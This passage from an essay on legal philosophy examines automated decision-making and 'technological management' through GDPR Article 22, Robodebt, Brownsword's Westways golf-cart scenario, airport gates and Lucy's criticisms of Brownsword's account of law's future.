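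Lucy's argument shows that a machine might be doing something other than adjudication. Susskind can accept this and still ask whether the café owner would be better off with the machine. If it gives her an answer this week for almost nothing, she may reasonably give up the human judge. But it doesn't follow that the state may make that choice for a defendant facing prison.

### The line in Article 22

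Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. In cases of contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

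The rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation might avoid it by putting a human at the end of the process. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap by holding that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The Dutch model, which only selected whose file an official would open, might still fall outside the rule.

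Brownsword calls Article 22 a red line and thinks it "might hold for some time" where people have had bad experiences with automation. He also expects communities to keep redrawing their red lines, which looks like the safer prediction so far. A few months after his article appeared, Britain passed the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaces its inherited version of Article 22 with a looser one. The Act permits most solely automated decisions if people can challenge them and obtain human intervention, but keeps tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the EU's own article to make the contract exception easier to use. Both changes move the law away from requiring a human to decide and towards making one available afterwards, a safeguard that Robodebt's victims had and that did not stop the scheme.

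### Do limits wait for better machines?

Robodebt is evidence against Brownsword's prediction that, for some time, limits on automation will mostly match what machines can do reliably. The government used the method for four years even though it was unreliable from the start. China's ban, at least on paper, applies however capable the machine is, which counts against his view that human-centricity will limit automation only once machines are much smarter.

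Vos, the Master of the Rolls, uses language models daily and finds their quality "generally remarkable". He expects machine decisions to become at least as reliable as human ones, and he predicts that people will come to accept them in small disputes. But he opposes any judicial decision made by a machine without the parties' free and fully informed consent. The European Convention on Human Rights guarantees an independent and impartial tribunal, and he believes an AI can probably never be one, though he acknowledges that some disagree. He also argues that only legislation could remove the right to a human judge.

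Human-centricity already seems to be acting as a constraint here. But Vos also objects on practical grounds, because most countries have not built the specialised models that courts would need, or tested them for reliability and bias. Until someone does, a court that refuses to use a machine judge may be acting out of principle, caution, or both.

Consent is easier to find outside the courts. Vos describes an AI arbitrator from the American Arbitration Association for low-value construction disputes argued on documents alone. The AI evaluates the claims and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator then reviews. He sees no objection in principle when competent businesses agree to this. But he finds the line between assisting and deciding the hardest part of the subject, because a judge with 1,000 machine recommendations to check will end up approving them. Consent can also mean less when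 the courts are slow. A litigant offered a free answer in minutes or a judge's decision in a year may choose the machine only because of the delay, and a government could make that choice more common by underfunding the courts.

Brownsword once put less weight on having a human in the loop. In the Erewhon paper, named after Samuel Butler's novel about a people who destroy their machines, he argued that human dignity does not require a halt to smart machines, but he recommended precautions. International agencies would watch for threats to what he now calls the foundational conditions, and national commissions would help each community agree on terms for using the technology. Writing about self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, he argued that we should ask whether people designed the machine in line with their considered moral judgment, not whether a human was in the loop when it killed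 someone. This test is also useful for automated officials. Robodebt fails it, because government lawyers had advised before the scheme began that averaging did not fit the law.

Brownsword has published little on machine judges since generative AI arrived. *The Cambridge Handbook of the Governance of Technology* (Brownsword and DiMatteo, 2025) includes a chapter on robo-judges, but Georgios Dimitropoulos wrote it. Brownsword's (2025) chapter in *Law's Imperfect Governance* returns to his general dilemma about human and technological governance. He also listed *Generative AI and the Rule of Law* as forthcoming from Oxford University Press, but there was no sign by early December 2026 that it had appeared.

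His chapter in Deakin and Markou's 2020 book suggests why he gives judges so little attention. As Deakin and Markou summarise it, he sees technology undermining the idea of law as a system of rules, in some cases with large changes from the start. He considers the effects on adjudication much less significant than those on how law channels conduct. He therefore calls for a "new coherentism", in which lawyers would constantly check technological measures against the basic responsibilities of regulators, and for new institutions to support this.

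## Design that leaves nothing to judge: golf carts and airport gates

In Brownsword's third scenario, design stops people from breaking a rule, so no human or machine has to judge them. He illustrates this with Westways, a private golf club he invented, but he thinks its lessons apply equally to governments.

### Four ways to keep carts off the greens

When Westways first buys golf carts, its members drive them responsibly out of respect for one another. There is no rule to enforce, so if someone drives irresponsibly, other members can complain, but there is no formal case to decide.

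Then the membership changes and some drivers damage the greens. The club bans carts from the greens and fines anyone who breaks the ban, but this makes things worse, because some members treat the fine as a fee for driving where they like and the moral pressure to consider others weakens. Brownsword compares this with a study by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, who found that more parents collected their children late from Israeli day-care centres once the centres introduced fines for lateness. The ban also requires somebody to judge whether a wheel on the fringe counts as being on the green, whom to believe, and whether a driver who swerved to avoid a child has an excuse.

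The club then installs cameras, which give members a selfish reason to behave because they might get caught. But the cameras miss parts of the course, and Joe, who watches the screens, will look away for a couple of beers. The cameras also catch players cheating by a few inches when they replace their balls. The club now has better evidence about some carts, but it also has cheating cases it wasn't looking for and, if anyone reports Joe, a bribery case. Some members mutter about a loss of trust, and they vote to take the cameras down.

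Finally, the club modifies the carts. A cart that gets too close to a green sounds an alert, and if the driver ignores it, the cart stops. Considerate and selfish drivers alike now leave the greens undamaged, so their reasons make no practical difference and the club has no one to fine. The philosopher Mary Warnock had said that in embryology and genetics we can do many things, and the question is whether we ought to. Brownsword makes the reverse point that if we cannot do something, the question of whether we ought to does not arise.

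Westways is an easy case because the club owns the carts, the members can vote, and software can locate the edge of a green. But no device could stop a member from being inconsiderate in general. Brownsword also doubts that people would accept every technical fix, and asks how the members would react to a robot that patrolled the greens with lethal force. He leaves open how closely the future will resemble the story.

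### The airport gate

Brownsword's real-world example is a modern international airport. Ordinary law still binds passengers, but the airport controls where they go mainly through its layout. A gate opens only when it has scanned a valid boarding pass or recognised the passenger's face. Someone without a pass cannot get through, so nobody has to prosecute them for being on the wrong side.

The gate prevents arguments about what passengers did, but it leaves more to judge than the golf cart does because people can still argue about whether the machine was right. It checks each passenger against a rule about who may pass, and the check can go wrong. A passenger whose valid pass will not scan has a dispute, and needs to find a member of staff who can open the gate. Brownsword mentions that airports also use AI to profile passengers and assess the risk they present. A traveller marked as a risk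 may want to know why, much as Eric Loomis wanted to know how COMPAS had scored him.

### What disappears with the breach

Automated adjudication, such as eBay's, still begins with a complaint that somebody broke a rule. Under technological management there may be no breach, and so no defendant, hearing or judgment. Brownsword treats the two as separate subjects of debate in his 2025 article. A community could reasonably accept one and reject the other.

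The modified carts also leave no room for excuses, though Brownsword does not make this point when he tells the Westways story. Suppose a player collapses on a green and a friend tries to drive across to help. Under the ban, the friend could drive first and explain later, and a sensible committee would waive the fine. The modified cart would just stop. The club could add an emergency button, but members might then press it without an emergency, and the committee would be judging excuses again.

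The consequences for mercy and appeal are also inferences from his account. Mercy requires somebody to have done wrong. An honest version of Joe could have let a first offender off with a warning, but a driver whom the cart has stopped has done nothing that needs forgiving. The driver loses little by this, because there is no fine either. There is also no ruling to appeal against. A member can ask the committee to move the boundary, but that would change the policy for everyone.

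In a 2019 article, Brownsword and the legal philosopher Deryck Beyleveld discuss civil disobedience using an example from the writer Evgeny Morozov. Rosa Parks refused to give up her seat on a segregated bus after the driver extended the white section to include it. Morozov argues that a bus with sensors and facial recognition would have allocated the seats in advance, so she would never have been in a position to refuse. Laws change partly because people break them openly and make others confront what the law requires. In *Technology, Governance and Respect for the Law*, Brownsword (2023) concludes that when machines govern, the question of whether people should respect the law becomes redundant.

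### Doing right without a choice

Brownsword's main objection is that when people can do only the right thing, they are not acting freely, and so not as agents. They cannot take responsibility or credit for what they do. For example, a passenger who cannot get through the gate without a pass does not show honesty by staying out.

He qualifies this for security or safety measures, which people might accept, as they seem to at airports. But he thinks people should still ask whether such a measure fits their community's values and, above all, whether it leaves the conditions for human agency intact.

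His objection goes too far if it means that nobody can act well without an alternative. In *The Death of Law*, an essay on technological management, Lucy (2022) points out that people can have good reasons of their own for complying with a requirement they cannot break. Working out those reasons is an exercise of agency. A Westways member who would never have driven on a green is just as considerate after the club modifies the carts, but she can no longer show it, so the other members cannot tell who is considerate.

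### Making crime impossible

Beyleveld and Brownsword ask whether a state may prevent crime in this way. They start from the American philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that anyone who has purposes needs certain basic conditions to pursue any of them. Each person must therefore claim a right to those conditions. The only basis for this claim is having purposes, which everyone else has too, so consistency requires each person to grant others the same right. Beyleveld and Brownsword accept that some philosophers reject the second or third step. In their view, a serious crime attacks these shared conditions, and the main purpose of punishment is to denounce the crime.

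Beyleveld and Brownsword set a very high standard for restricting people because of what they might do. The state must have evidence beyond reasonable doubt that the person would otherwise have committed a crime. The restriction must be necessary and proportionate, and the person must be able to demand reasons and challenge it. The same standard applies when the state restricts a whole class of people because they fit a profile. Beyleveld and Brownsword concede that predictive algorithms may not yet meet this standard. A tool that was wrong about one person in ten would surely fail to meet it.

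Beyleveld and Brownsword are more relaxed about physical design. After a man drove a car into pedestrians on Westminster Bridge in March 2017, one possible response was to install concrete barriers to keep vehicles off the pavement. They consider how such measures affect different people. Those who would have behaved well anyway lose the chance to show it, and may stop seeing the matter as a moral one. Those who would have offended if they could get away with it do no harm, but nobody finds out that they needed moral persuasion. Conscientious objectors can no longer refuse to comply.

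This last effect troubles them most. If there is reasonable doubt that a measure protects the basic conditions, they think design should probably be a last resort. Otherwise, they see no general reason to prefer rules to design, as long as the measure fits the community's values and people remember why it is there. A criminal trial can treat the offender as someone open to moral argument, but it happens only after the victim has suffered.

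Their standard of proof does not fit the barrier, because the barrier restricts every driver on the bridge and almost none of them would have attacked anyone. The best answer is that the barrier takes away only the option of driving on the pavement, which no driver was entitled to, so the state needs no proof about any particular person. By the same reasoning, a gate that checks everyone's boarding pass is easy to defend, while software that picks out some passengers as dangerous is much harder, because it restricts people based on a prediction about them.

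### A rule of law for carts and gates

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller held that laws should be general, public, clear, stable, consistent, possible to obey and not retroactive, and that officials should follow them. In *Technological management and the rule of law*, Brownsword (2016) considers whether and how these principles could apply where technology manages conduct without rules. Some of them hardly apply at Westways, because the modified cart makes every driver comply and cannot stop anyone retroactively. Others still matter. Members should know what the carts will do, the club should not move the boundary every week, and the carts should stop where the club said they would.

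By 2019, Brownsword was arguing that lawyers should rework the rule of law to cover technological measures. His "new coherentism" would apply to measures introduced by private companies as well as by governments. Lawyers assessing a facial recognition gate would ask whether it leaves enough room for human agency, respects the community's fundamental values, such as privacy, and balances convenience fairly against other interests.

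The extension to private companies matters because, as Lucy observes, car manufacturers could enforce speed limits by design without involving any legislature. In his review of Brownsword's books, Lucy imagines that the checks might require designers to disclose their measures in advance and an independent technology commission or law reform body to audit them.

Brownsword has since made good governance his starting point. The philosopher Seth Lazar had read him as treating government by law as fundamental, whereas Lazar thinks legality is only one expression of deeper values about fair procedure. In a footnote to his 2025 article, Brownsword replies that he had assumed a conventional view of law for the sake of argument, and that his new focus brings him "very close" to Lazar. Good governance is a better basis for assessing Westways, because the most important question about the carts is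 whether the members had a fair say in the change, and Fuller's principles do not cover that.

### Lucy's criticisms

Lucy admires Brownsword's books but makes three criticisms of them through imaginary historians writing in 2061. One is that Brownsword describes a gradual transition from Law 1.0 to Law 3.0, when there was a clean break between traditional legal thinking and a regulatory approach. The regulatory approach treats anything people dislike as a problem and anything that works as a solution, much as a mechanic does when fixing a car. The historians think it was fully established by the late 1970s.

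The Westways example partly supports Lucy. The committee adopted the fine, the cameras and the modified carts all to keep carts off the greens, so its thinking changed when it introduced the fine. But for drivers, the decisive change is the modified cart, because it is the first measure they cannot disobey. Brownsword's division is therefore more useful for understanding what happens to courts. Lucy's own history also counts against the clean break he describes. He shows that Parliament appointed four committees in 1751 to review the mass of Acts on trade, highways, felonies and the poor, so policy-driven lawmaking was already worrying people in the age of Law 1.0.

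Lucy also thinks Brownsword underplays the power of courts to develop the law. His historians describe judges who face the first driverless car accidents. The judges start with the law on dangerous animals and, over a decade or so, work out a general principle of liability without fault. Other courts leave the matter to elected politicians, wait two decades and then copy the first group. Brownsword's 2019 book had quoted the view that regulators should settle such questions after democratic debate.

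Lucy is right that courts can do this, but his example is fictional. In Britain, Parliament acted first, with a 2018 Act that makes insurers liable for accidents that insured cars cause while driving themselves. Brownsword still maintains that judges usually lack the mandate and resources to manage technological change. Lucy's view faces another difficulty because judges develop the law by deciding disputes. If design prevents most breaches, they will have fewer disputes to decide, although people injured by faulty carts will still bring claims.

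The third criticism is about equality. Feudal law gave nobles, serfs and clergy different rights, whereas modern law applies the same general rules to everyone. Lucy says Brownsword almost completely missed the value of this. His historians describe software that issues each citizen with personal legal instructions, which protesters call "Feudalism 2.0". Technological management need not treat people unequally, since the Westways carts treat all members alike. But the club could quietly program the captain's cart to go anywhere. If it wrote the same privilege into the rules, every member could read it and object.

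### The end of law's judgment

In *The Death of Law*, Lucy makes the bolder prediction that the way modern law judges people will disappear. Modern law presumes that people have the same basic capacities and rights, judges them by the same standards and accepts only a few excuses. A driver who causes a crash cannot escape liability by proving that he was getting divorced, had flu and had slept badly. The law holds him to the standard of a reasonably competent driver, whatever his character or circumstances. A golf cart designed to stop at the edge of the green involves no judgment of its driver.

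Lucy thinks this will happen because politicians and many lawyers have come to see litigation as a disease. He cites figures showing that US federal courts resolved 15.2% of civil cases at trial in 1940 but only 1.8% in 2002. In Ontario, civil trials fell from about 5,000 a year in the mid-1970s to just over 1,000 in 2003. English courts have pushed people towards mediation, and the government has cut legal aid. The most drastic cure would be to make disputes impossible. Lucy links this to the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who argued that modern governments manage whole populations by monitoring and correcting measures such as disease and accident rates. On this view, litigation is another rate to bring down, and technological management could do this continuously.

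The figures show that fewer cases reach trial, but people may not be having fewer disputes. Lucy attributes part of the fall to changes in court procedure and legal practice. His evidence explains why governments might want technological management, but it does not show that they will use it everywhere. Speed limiters are a useful test because cars that cannot break the limit are one of Lucy's main examples. In 2019 Brownsword interpreted an EU proposal for such devices as technological management. The resulting law has required speed assistance in all new cars since July 2024, but drivers must be able to override it.

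Lucy expects law to be obsolete at least two decades before 2061. *In the year 2061* (Brownsword 2015) more cautiously forecasts that technological management will by then "co-exist" with legal, moral and social norms. The speed limiters fit Brownsword's forecast better so far. Lucy is not wholly committed to his own forecast, since the historians in his review describe countries where traditional law survives and flourishes.

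Brownsword does not appear to have published a reply to Lucy as of early December 2026. He commented on a draft of *The Death of Law*, and his 2025 article cites both that essay and the review as contributions to a new way of thinking about law. The article does not answer Lucy's criticisms.
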